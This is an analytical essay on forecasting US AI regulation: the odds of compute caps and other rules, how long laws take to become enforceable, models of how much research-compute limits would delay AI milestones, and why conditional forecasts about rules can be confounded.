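Groups of forecasters and policy experts have tried to estimate the probability of US government actions. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month AI pause, held a two-day workshop with about 20 participants. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced and how much companies and countries cooperated. Experts then identified the developments most likely to lead to each scenario, and the organisers turned these into questions about government policies and agreements between companies. On average, five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus published the median forecasts with a warning that they had only "low to moderate resilience".

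In one comparison, participants gave a 51% or 68% chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, depending on hardware policy. Comparing these figures gives an estimate of a policy's effect, but not of how likely the policy is.

One group of participants also wrote a story in which terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in 2026, and the scandal leads countries to agree on a pause. The story illustrates how a pause could come about and isn't a forecast. The real Hugging Face breach of 2026 had a much smaller effect. It led to new bills within days, but Congress had not passed a federal AI law by late November. Whether the US government counts as having acted depends on the resolution rule, because a question that counted orders to a single company would include the June suspension of Anthropic's models.

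The workshop defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that led one senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. This is easy to check but measures the wrong thing, because expressing concern takes far less political effort than passing a law. A forecaster who wants to know how an incident would affect legislation should define the incident by its damage, such as deaths or financial losses.

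*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a later three-hour workshop on whether the government would lead the project that builds the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy made individual estimates, discussed them and then revised them, without having to reach a consensus. The organisers gave them data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 23% of past AI developments but 78% of megaprojects, so the answer depended heavily on which group seemed most similar to the future project.

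The average estimate was 34%, with an average 90% confidence interval from 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. A government-led consortium was the most likely form, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9%. A government laboratory and nationalising a company each received 4%, and legal compulsion 3%. Discussion changed these views very little, which suggests that longer meetings would not have reduced the uncertainty much.

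The 34% can't be used as the weight of any of the five regimes. A project counted as government-led only if the government could start and stop training and also owned the finished model. A private project that the president could halt would not count if the government didn't acquire the model, even though the power to halt it could have a large effect on timelines. The estimate is also conditional on the US developing this AI first, and by 2035. If a forecaster gave that condition a 70% chance, the unconditional probability of a government-led project would be about 24%.

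### A probability tree for a limit on research compute

A forecaster can estimate the probability of a cap on research compute by breaking the estimate into smaller steps. The example below does this for a cap in force at the start of 2030, using illustrative numbers.

| Route | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Congress acts before January 2029 | 0.4 (passes) × 0.25 (survives a veto) × 0.5 (in force in time) | 5% |
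| The earlier route fails, and a new government acts in 2029 | 0.95 × 0.5 (willing president) × 0.5 (passes) × 0.6 (in force in time) | About 14% |
| Total | | About 19% |

Each probability has to assume that the previous steps have happened. The 0.25, for instance, is the chance that a bill to cap AI research survives once it has enough Republican support to pass the Senate, or is part of a defence bill that Trump wants to sign, rather than the chance that he would sign an arbitrary bill to cap AI research. The probability for the last step also includes the chance that regulators use their power to set a cap.

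The 0.6 is the hardest number to defend. The next president takes office on 20 January 2029, which leaves less than a year for Congress to pass a law and for the cap to take effect. Most of the House SAFE AI Act would start only after 18 months, so a similar law signed on inauguration day would miss the deadline by more than six months. A forecaster who keeps the 0.6 needs a reason to expect a law that takes effect almost immediately. Lowering it to 0.2 cuts the total from 19% to about 10%.

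A serious incident would change the probabilities of several steps at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance of one before January 2029. After an incident, the bill has an 80% chance of passing and a 40% chance of surviving a veto. Without one, the chances are 30% and 15%. These figures average out to those in the table. The early route still contributes 5% overall, which combines a 16% chance after an incident with a chance of about 2% otherwise. If the incident happened and nothing else changed, the total for 2030 would rise to about 29%. A forecaster who records the two cases separately can update quickly when there is news.

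The forecaster can build similar trees for pre-release approval and an international agreement, counting each future only under its most restrictive regime. The remaining probability goes to disclosure and audit rules or voluntary commitments.

### How the probabilities change over time

A regime weight applies to a specific date, so for new laws the delay between a bill and an enforceable rule can matter more than the vote. Even if Congress passed the House SAFE AI Act and the president signed it on the day the new Congress convened, most of its provisions would not apply until July 2028. For them to be in force by the start of 2030, the president would have to sign the bill by the end of June 2028. If the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, the bill's ordinary powers would take effect too late to delay that milestone under any plausible timetable.

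People disagree about how long this process takes. One reader commenting on an AI Futures Project post about slowing AI development argued that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, even with steady political support. A bill has to pass through several committees, win 60 Senate votes and be reconciled between the chambers. An agency then needs money and staff before it can write the detailed rule, and writing it typically takes another 12 to 24 months. After that, companies can sue, and a single judge can suspend the rule.

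The reader's examples suggest the process could be somewhat faster. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened corporate accounting, became law about eight months after Enron collapsed. The reader gives 15 months for the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, but President Obama signed them 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. Adding 12 to 24 months of rulemaking to these cases gives roughly two to four years. The process would take six years only if there were long delays in setting up the agency or in court, or if Congress started slowly because no catastrophe had forced it to act.

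Another reader replied that emergency bills can go from draft to signature in days, as some did after 11 September 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic. How soon a signed law produces an enforceable rule depends on how much it leaves for an agency to do. The AI Kill Switch Act would require rules within 90 days, and the House SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt AI development or use almost immediately. Congress could also write a cap directly into a statute.

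This disagreement greatly affects the tree's total. If every rule took at least four years from January 2027, none would be in force by the start of 2030 and the total would be zero. If every law took effect immediately, both "in force in time" steps would have a probability of 1 and the total would be about 33%. A forecaster should therefore spend at least as much effort on how a bill takes effect as on whether it passes.

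The president can also act without a new statute, which the tree leaves out. The AI Futures Project argued in its post that the government could already require companies to slow down with little preparation. The reader who predicted four to six years doubted that this would be legal. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't authorise tariffs, which makes a novel use of the same law for AI harder to defend. The Defense Production Act exists mainly to make factories produce more, so using it to make data centres do less would also be new.

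These are serious legal obstacles to a lasting cap, but they may not prevent a short one. The suspension of Anthropic's models shows that the executive branch can restrict a company within weeks, and an order could delay research while courts considered it. But the next president could easily withdraw an executive order. Executive action therefore deserves some weight in 2027 and 2028, when a new statute is unlikely to be in force, but its weight after January 2029 depends on who wins the presidency.

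Statutes can be repealed too. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law and later repealed and replaced it. A federal cap would face the same risk after the 2028 and 2030 elections, especially if it passed with narrow support or in response to an incident that voters have since forgotten. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance that a rule is in force at each date, which can fall as well as rise, rather than the chance that Congress ever passes it.

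## Calculating the delay from a limit on compute or research

After estimating how likely a limit on research compute is, a forecaster has to work out how many months it would add to the timeline. This depends on how the limit works. One law might cut a company's research compute to a fifth and then let it grow as before, which would add a roughly fixed number of months. Another might leave existing compute alone but halve its rate of growth, and published models give widely different estimates of that delay.

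### A one-time cut and a lower growth rate

Suppose a company's research compute doubles every six months, about as fast as the compute used to train machine-learning models has grown since the early 2010s. Cutting it to a fifth removes about 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5), which take about 14 months to regrow. Because compute still grows at the same rate as before, the company stays about 14 months behind the compute it would otherwise have had. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues that companies that gave up a large share of their compute would lose less ground than people might expect, because each step up in capability requires multiplicatively more compute.

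Halving the growth rate has almost no effect at first. Compute then doubles every 12 months instead of every six, so a level that was six months away takes 12 months to reach, and one that was 24 months away takes 48. The fivefold cut therefore causes a longer delay than slower growth does for any level the company would have reached within 14 months, and a shorter delay for later levels.

The length of the first delay depends on how fast compute regrows. According to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, AI companies' compute triples each year, so it doubles about every seven and a half months. At that rate, recovering from a fivefold cut would take almost 18 months.

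Depending on its wording, a law can cut research compute once or stop it from growing. A cap on the share of compute that a company spends on research works like a one-time cut, because the company's total keeps growing. A tax that doubled the price of chips would also be close to a one-time cut, since it would halve what a fixed budget buys and cause a delay of about six months. A ceiling on the absolute amount of research compute is much stricter because it stops growth.

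These figures are delays in reaching a level of compute. Converting them into delays in capability requires a model of how compute produces progress.

### Why time horizons might grow in step with compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives, in four steps, that the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

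1. The time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of algorithms *A*. If a 1% increase in this product raises the horizon by *η*%, the horizon's growth rate is *η* times the sum of the growth rates of *C* and *A*.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, at a rate proportional to *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*, where *E* is the compute spent on experiments. A larger *λ* means that extra experiments help more, and a larger *β* means that new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. When *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*.
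3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. The horizon's growth rate is then *η*(1 + *λ*/*β*) times the growth rate of research compute.
4. METR's time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, which implies that *η* was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

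The same equations can be used to calculate the delay from a one-time cut in compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, their product grows 14-fold a year, and a company could make up a fivefold loss of training compute in about seven months. But the cut also reduces experiments, so algorithms fall behind where they would otherwise have been. The delay is therefore about seven months for the earliest milestones and rises towards 14 months for later ones.

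The most important assumption is that compute, rather than labour, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research improve AI software faster and faster without additional chips. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model applies only until this begins. They also test a version in which human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

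Human staff therefore make little difference, but AI researchers could make more. If AI agents increased the effective workforce tenfold a year while compute grew fourfold, the same formula implies that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by only about 28%. That probably understates the effect of a limit on compute, because AI researchers also run on chips, and a company with fewer chips for research could run fewer of them.

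### Testing the relationship

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *η* is constant on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so differences between them should mainly reflect compute. If the theory is right, a plot of the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of compute should show two parallel straight lines, one for each family.

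A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing each model family and benchmark its own starting level (the shared-slope R², from 30 data points). The trend flattened slightly for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which isn't the most efficient use of compute for a large model. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 94.9%. The fitted slope is about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon a little less than three times as long.

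This is reasonable evidence for the first step of the argument, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. It doesn't test the second step, that algorithms improve in proportion to experimental compute, because the algorithms were held constant. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's less carefully than METR normally does. They don't consider the evidence decisive.

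The two families also differ from today's frontier models in how they improved. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses OpenAI's data on pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. The data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models. A test on models that differ mainly in pretraining scale may not show how much those other improvements depend on compute.

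### The delays that follow

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. On this path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, it reaches the one-month horizon seven years later than it would on the old trend.

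The delay is longer at 80% reliability and for longer horizons because AI reaches them later, so more of the remaining progress takes place after compute growth has slowed. If the returns to compute are diminishing, as the slight flattening in the data might suggest, the delays become much larger. AI would then reach a one-week horizon at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

These delays show the effect of slower growth in investment, not of a law, and Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth is likely to slow in any case. A forecaster who wants the effect of a rule should therefore compare compute under the rule with the compute they expect without it, rather than with the historical trend. If OpenAI's spending was going to slow in 2028 anyway, a cap that produced the same path would add no delay. Whitfill and colleagues provide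 a web tool that converts any path of compute into a path of time horizons, so a forecaster can run both compute paths through it and take the difference.

### What the 2026 measurements change

Whitfill and colleagues start from a time horizon that doubles every seven months, and later measurements have been well above that trend. Doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 would have given a horizon of about five hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. That model's horizon was about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its wide confidence interval was slightly above the trend. METR changed its task suite between the two measurements, so the comparison is rough, but it implies a doubling time of a little under four months.

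This brings some milestones forward so far that the projected slowdown would hardly affect them. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would get there around May 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, and at seven months it would get there in spring 2028. Most of the four-year delay would disappear for that milestone, although harder ones would still be delayed by years.

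The faster trend is also a problem for the theory, because the ratio between the growth rates of time horizons and compute can't be constant if time horizons are growing almost twice as fast as before and compute isn't. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which is further evidence against a constant ratio. A METR employee writes, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it.

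A forecaster could re-estimate the ratio from recent data and keep the rest of the method. In the model, halving compute growth would still double the time to each milestone, but the delays would be shorter because the milestones are closer. This method would overestimate the delays if AI labour caused the faster trend. Progress would then depend partly on AI labour, which the model leaves out, so halving compute growth would slow progress by less than half.

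### A model in which AI speeds up research

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period that Whitfill and colleagues exclude, when AI does much of the research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures capability on an index *F* that runs from 0 at Automated Coder (AC) to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). If *K* is a company's total compute and *x* is the share it spends on capability research, then

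speed of progress = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^½

The first term, *φ*(*F*), is research productivity. It rises with capability because better AI does research faster, and in Gan's calibration it is ten times as high at TED-AI as at AC. Research compute has diminishing returns because it is raised to the power of one half, so four times as much only doubles the speed.

Without a rule, the company spends half its compute on capability research, its total compute doubles every six months, and it goes from AC to TED-AI in 18 months. The 18-month figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, while Gan assumed the exponent and the tenfold increase in productivity. Gan says the scenario shows what those judgements imply and is not a set of estimates. The results below are calculated from these illustrative values.

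If a rule fixes the research share at *x* from the moment AC arrives, the time *T* to TED-AI in months satisfies

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + (2^1.5 − 1) × √(0.5/*x*)

With *x* at 0.5, this gives 18 months. For a cut to 10%, the square root is √5, or about 2.24, and the right-hand side is about 5.09, so the time is 12 × log₂ 5.09, or about 28 months. For a cut to 5%, the time is about 33 months.

The fivefold cut delays the company by about ten months, much less than the 22 months implied by a constant slowdown. When the rule begins, research slows to 1/√5, or about 0.45, of its former speed. At that speed, work that would have taken 18 months takes 40. But the company's total compute keeps doubling, so after 14 months a 10% share contains as many chips as a 50% share did at the start. Even if the company made no progress in those 14 months, it could then follow its original path exactly, which Gan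 calls a replay. Because it does make some progress, the delay must be shorter than 14 months.

Nobody has measured the exponent, so a forecaster should try several values. The table shows the months from AC to TED-AI, with the model refitted for each value so that the transition takes 18 months without a rule.

| Exponent on research compute | Research share cut to 10% | Research share cut to 5% |
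|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24 | 27 |
| 0.5 (Gan's value) | 28 | 33 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 36 |
| 1 | 31 | 37 |

The fivefold cut adds six to 13 months across this range. Other assumptions matter less for this cut. If total compute tripled each year instead of quadrupling, the journey would take about 30 months at a 10% share. If the journey took 36 months without a rule, a possibility Gan also considers, the cut would add about 13 months, close to the limit of 14 months.

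### Where the two models disagree

Gan's equation and the theory of Whitfill and colleagues give similar delays for a one-time cut but very different delays for slower growth. In Gan's calibration, halving the growth rate of compute when AC arrives lengthens the time to TED-AI from 18 months to 22 or 23. In the theory of Whitfill and colleagues, it would double the time to any later milestone, so TED-AI would take 36 months.

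The reason is that the two models differ on what happens when compute stops growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, new ideas become harder to find and growth in the time horizon gradually falls toward zero. In Gan's model, a fixed stock of chips keeps producing progress, which speeds up as AI improves. Freezing research compute at its AC level would delay TED-AI by about 14 months, to month 32.

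Anthropic's acceleration suggests that Gan's structure is the better guide once AI contributes heavily to research, although it doesn't confirm Gan's numbers. Before that point, the theory of Whitfill and colleagues is supported by more data, so a forecaster could start with it and switch to Gan's equation at AC. The difference between their estimates is a useful measure of the uncertainty about a growth limit's effect.

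An absolute ceiling can still be very strict in Gan's model. If a law permanently held research compute at a fifth of its AC level, TED-AI would take about 71 months. A law that limited research to 10% of the compute the company owns at any given time would start at the same level, but TED-AI would take only 28 months. Two bills that look equally strict when they take effect could therefore lead to TED-AI dates more than three and a half years apart.

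The model also shows why a temporary rule delays progress by less than the rule's length. Suppose a company stops all capability research for a year as soon as it reaches AC, but continues to receive new chips. Its compute quadruples during the pause, so it restarts at twice its original speed and reaches TED-AI about 23 months after AC. The 12-month pause delays TED-AI by only five months, although milestones just after the restart arrive almost a year late. If the company spent that year at a 10% research share instead, TED-AI would be delayed by about three months.

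This catch-up depends on the company buying chips throughout the pause and moving them back into research as soon as the pause ends. The company would catch up less if the law also stopped new data centres, or if research returned to normal gradually.

### The AI Futures Project's proposals

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed several rules that a forecaster could put into these models. One would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Another would let companies use only AI systems that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research. The group recommends choosing one of these two rules, not both. It also suggests a pause as a stopgap while the government prepares a more complicated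 rule.

The AI Futures Project hopes to enforce the safety requirement by making companies publish whatever they do with their safety compute. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, because many projects mix the two. But if companies had to publish the work, they would have little reason to use that compute for capability research, because competitors would get the results for free. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and increase it to 25% only if the arrangement worked.

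When the group ran the proposal through its own timeline model, it assumed that this enforcement would be imperfect. It treated the published safety research as adding as much to capability as another 5% of compute, so the effective research share was 10% rather than 5%. In Gan's calibration, that shortens the time to TED-AI by about five months, from 33 to 28. The extra 5% matters so much because the official share is small. It would make hardly any difference to a company that already spent half its compute on research.

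The delay depends on the customer requirement. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that safety compute delays capability dates if it is taken from research but not if it is taken from customers. Suppose a company spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers, as in Gan's scenario, and a law requires only that safety rise to 25%. TED-AI arrives about three months late if the company takes the extra 20 percentage points from research, and on schedule if it takes them from customers. A forecaster modelling a safety requirement without a customer requirement has to judge which the company would choose, and a company in a race has a reason to protect its research.

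*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) developed the idea further in November. Under its proposal, each company would log the work its chips do, classify it as capability research or something else, and regularly publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. A cap would limit the share of compute that goes to capability research. In the paper's example, reallocation reduces that share from 66% to 20%, and most of the freed compute goes to customers.

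Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure, since cutting the research share from 66% to 15% removes about 2.1 doublings of compute, which take almost 13 months to regrow. In Gan's calibration, the same cut adds about nine months between AC and TED-AI. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but Gan's result isn't independent confirmation because the calibration uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate of how long the intelligence explosion would last.

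Both figures depend on how much compute companies spend on research today. Larsen and Dean use 66% as an example, but *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* suggests that OpenAI already uses about half of its compute, or more, to serve customers. If research starts at 50% of compute, a 15% cap would add about seven months in Gan's calibration rather than nine. If companies are already moving compute to customers because it is profitable, part of the reallocation would happen without a law, and the forecaster should subtract that part from the effect of the cap.

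Evasion would shorten the delay further. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, and that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that meant six percentage points of a company's compute, a 15% cap would in practice allow 21%. The delay from a starting share of 66% would then fall from about nine months to seven.

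### When each rule adds time

Capping research's share of compute and restricting AI research to older models can delay TED-AI by similar amounts, but they slow progress at different stages. According to the AI Futures Project, progress under the older-model rule is faster than under the cap at lower capability levels and slower at higher ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) likewise finds that the cap spreads the delay over the period from AC to TED-AI, while the older-model rule slows development late in that period.

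A nine-month restriction has little effect when AI improves slowly, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as a new one. When AI improves quickly, the older model is much less capable at research. The AI Futures Project therefore expects the rule to have larger effects if the takeoff (the period of rapid AI-driven progress) is fast. It also suggests that people who doubt AI will accelerate research much should find the rule easy to accept, since they would expect it to have little effect.

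In Gan's model, the older-model rule replaces the productivity of today's AI with that of AI from some months earlier. Gan finds that a 21-month restriction delays TED-AI by a year, about as much as cutting the research share to 7.7%. The next table uses the same equation for the nine-month restriction that the AI Futures Project proposes. It assumes that each rule starts at AC and shows how many months after AC a company reaches each point on the capability index.

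| Point on the index | No rule | Research share cut to 10% | AI research limited to models at least nine months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11 | 19 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 24 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 27 | 23 |
| 1 (TED-AI) | 18 | 28 | 26 |

The share cut delays the halfway point of the index by about nine months, and the older-model rule delays it by less than five. The second half of the index takes three months with no rule, four with the share cut and six with the older-model rule. The older-model rule therefore leaves more time at the highest capability levels, even though its total delay is shorter.

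These differences matter when a forecast's milestone lies partway between AC and TED-AI, as the Superhuman AI Researcher does. A forecaster who estimated each rule's delay to TED-AI and then applied it to an earlier milestone would considerably overestimate the effect of the older-model rule. Placing a milestone on Gan's index requires judgement, because the index isn't based on a benchmark.

The starting date has a similar effect. The AI Futures Project expects compute shares that take effect before AC to delay AC itself but to lengthen the period after it by less. If a rule begins when AC is still two years away, most of the delay it causes could come before AI-driven research begins. In August, the group members' median forecasts for AC ranged from 2027 to 2030, so they disagreed about how useful it would be to start immediately.

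Some proposed limits would tighten as AI capability rises. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pauses don't maximise the time available at the most critical capability levels, and recommends limits on research compute that change over time and a tax on deployment that depends on capability. The AI Futures Project's preferred rule, a limit on each company's monthly risk as judged by outside assessors, would also restrict progress most when AI is most dangerous. A single slowdown factor can't represent rules like these, so the forecaster has to let the research share, or the speed of progress itself, vary with capability and then add up the time spent at each level.

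## Asking forecasters how much a rule would slow progress

Audits, approval before release and legal liability don't limit compute directly, so a forecaster can't simply enter them into models that convert a compute limit into a delay. Researchers can instead ask forecasters how much such a rule would slow AI. The answers are hard to interpret, partly because forecasters may have different rules in mind. Congress is also more likely to pass a rule when AI is advancing quickly, so a simple comparison of forecasts with and without a rule can make a restriction appear to speed AI up.

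### Writing the question

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that AI systems with access to developers' code and research notes should forecast the risk of disasters, and that high forecasts should trigger regulation. Abaluck argues that each forecast should be as precise as a prediction-market contract, specifying the condition, the outcome, the deadline, the places covered and the AI model's role in causing the outcome. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI releases GPT-7 before June 2028 without certain biosecurity safeguards, and the outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029.

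A question about how a rule affects timelines needs a slightly different list. The table gives an example for approval before release.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Milestone | A US company reaches Automated Coder (AC) |
| Rule | No company may release a frontier model until CAISI approves it. CAISI has 90 days to decide, and internal use is exempt |
| Start date | The Senate votes in June 2027, and the rule applies from 1 January 2028 |
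| Enforcement | Fines of $2 million a day, and the courts let the rule take effect on time |
| History held fixed | Everything before the final Senate vote, including AI capabilities, investment and any serious incidents |

Each respondent estimates the date of AC if the bill passes and the date if it fails by a single vote after the same history. The difference is that person's estimate of the delay. Taking the median of these differences is better than comparing the two group medians, because the median respondent for one date may not be the median respondent for the other.

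The answer depends on when the two histories separate. Companies might rush out releases or hire compliance staff in the six months between the vote and the start date. The rule's effect includes these reactions if the histories separate at the vote, but not if they separate in January 2028. The question also has to describe policy in the world where the bill fails. If respondents expect the president to impose the same rule there by executive order, they will report almost no delay.

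For audits, the most important detail is what happens to a company that fails one. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* counts a law requiring safety evaluations only if those evaluations could in principle lead to a ban on training or deploying a model. Another Manifold question, written after the government's June action against Anthropic's models, counts any binding federal restriction on access to a model, including export-control directives and executive orders. Neither definition would cover an audit law whose only consequence was a published report, even though such a law belongs in the disclosure and audit regime.

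Liability is harder to specify because it doesn't impose a waiting period. Its effect depends on who can sue, what standard of care the courts apply and how much companies expect to pay. A real bill may also combine liability with other rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block models, and override state AI laws. The first two provisions could slow developers down, and the third could speed them up. A forecaster's estimate for the whole bill would therefore not give the effect of a bill with only one of these provisions.

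One way to help respondents is to ask separately about each way a rule could cause delay: how long it would hold up finished models, how much research compute and staff time compliance would take, and how much investment would fall. Some of these answers can be used as inputs to a timeline model. For instance, under Gan's calibration, an audit that took 5% of a company's research compute from AC onwards would delay top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by only about nine days.

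### Why a conditional forecast can mislead

Suppose AI is equally likely to be advancing fast or slowly, and a rule would make AI less likely to reach a milestone by 2030 in either case.

| | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this world | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the rule passes | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of the milestone by 2030 without the rule | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of the milestone by 2030 with the rule | 60% | 10% |

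The rule passes in 25% of futures (20% fast and 5% slow), so if it passes, there is an 80% chance that the world is fast (0.20/0.25). The probability of the milestone given the rule is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%.

If the rule doesn't pass, the chance that the world is fast is 40% (0.30/0.75), and the probability of the milestone is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20%, or 44%. The rule lowers the probability of the milestone by 20 percentage points in the fast world and 10 in the slow one, an average of 15, but anyone who compared the two forecasts would conclude that it raises the probability by 6 points.

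That average treats the two worlds as equally likely, so it is the effect of imposing the rule regardless of how AI is progressing. The effect is larger in the futures where Congress passes the rule, because four out of five of them are fast. Across all the futures where it passes, the rule lowers the chance of the milestone from 68% to 50%, a reduction of 18 points. A forecaster who multiplies the effect by the probability that the rule passes should use the 18 points.

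Statisticians call this problem confounding. A third factor, here the speed of AI progress, affects both the rule and the outcome. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which Kim Jong-un's hold on power affects both whether Hillary Clinton wins an election and whether the US suffers a nuclear attack. A market would then link her election to the attack even though one doesn't cause the other. Dynomight points out in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that this happens even if the market's conditional probabilities are perfect. Those probabilities describe what to expect on learning that an event has happened, which can differ from what would follow if someone made it happen.

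Some evidence suggests that forecasters expect more regulation if AI progresses quickly. In a Metaculus question with 52 forecasters, the chance that the US would restrict computing capacity before 2050 was 30% if AI matched human intelligence by 2040 and 15% if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, learning that the US will impose these restrictions should double the odds that AI matches human intelligence by 2040. In another Metaculus question, 28 forecasters gave a 3% chance that training would be paused because of a dangerous capability if an AI model passed a test of autonomous replication, and a 1% chance if none did.

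These figures are rough. Forecasters on a separate Metaculus question put the overall chance of compute restrictions before 2050 at 39.9%, above both the 30% and the 15%. If one person with consistent beliefs had given all three answers, the overall figure would lie between the other two. Different groups of forecasters gave these answers, possibly at different times, so the ratio between 30% and 15% is more trustworthy than either number.

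Confounding could also work in the opposite direction. A collapse in AI investment could slow progress and also weaken the industry's lobbying, which might make it easier for Congress to pass a rule. A conditional forecast would then overstate the rule's effect.

### Getting closer to the causal effect

A forecaster can reduce the problem by conditioning on the state of AI just before Congress passes the rule. In the example, asking separately about the fast world and the slow one gives the correct effects of 20 and 10 points. In practice, the question has to describe each world with measurements such as a benchmark score, how much AI speeds up researchers, and whether a serious incident has occurred. Even three measures with two levels each produce eight states, which is too many for most surveys. Asking respondents to imagine a bill that passes or fails by one vote achieves much the same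 thing with a single pair of questions, provided they picture the same history in both cases. Having them write down that history helps.

Another option is to ask about the speed of progress over the next year instead of the date of a distant milestone. Suppose respondents expect the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise by 15 points in the year after the vote if the bill fails and by 12 if it passes. The slowdown factor is then 12/15, or 0.8. Respondents can already see how fast AI is advancing when they answer, so they would infer less about its speed from the rule passing. The forecast for whichever outcome occurs can also be checked a year after the vote. But a one-year question misses most of the effect of lower investment, because data centres take more than a year to build. The measure also needs to include unreleased models, so that delayed releases aren't mistaken for slower research.

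The cleanest solution is to make the decision at random. Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy (government by conditional prediction markets), replies to Dynomight in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. If a coin toss decided whether the example's rule took effect, the rule would be equally likely in both worlds. The forecasts would then be 35% with the rule and 50% without it, and the 15-point difference would be the true average effect.

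Congress won't decide at random whether to regulate AI, but a regulator could randomise some details of a law, such as whether a model gets a 14-day or a 90-day review. This would give good evidence about how review length affects release dates, but weaker evidence about how it affects capability, because only a few companies develop frontier models and a company whose model is waiting for approval can still learn from its rivals.

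### Scoring the answers

Only one of the two forecasts in a conditional pair can be checked. When a condition fails, Metaculus annuls the forecast that depended on it. No AI model passed the replication test by the deadline, so Metaculus annulled the 3% forecast and scored only the 1% forecast, which resolved as "no". Annulment gives forecasters little reason to think hard about unlikely rules. If a rule has a 10% chance of passing, a forecast that assumes it passes has only a 10% chance of being scored.

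Forecasters can also wait a very long time for a score. In one pair of questions (Metaculus 2023), they predicted when weakly general AI would arrive, depending on whether China had a frontier AI lab before 2026. The pair closed to new forecasts at the end of 2025, but it won't resolve until that AI arrives, and its scheduled resolution date is 2200. After a question closes, forecasters can't revise their answers when new evidence appears, such as METR's report on Anthropic.

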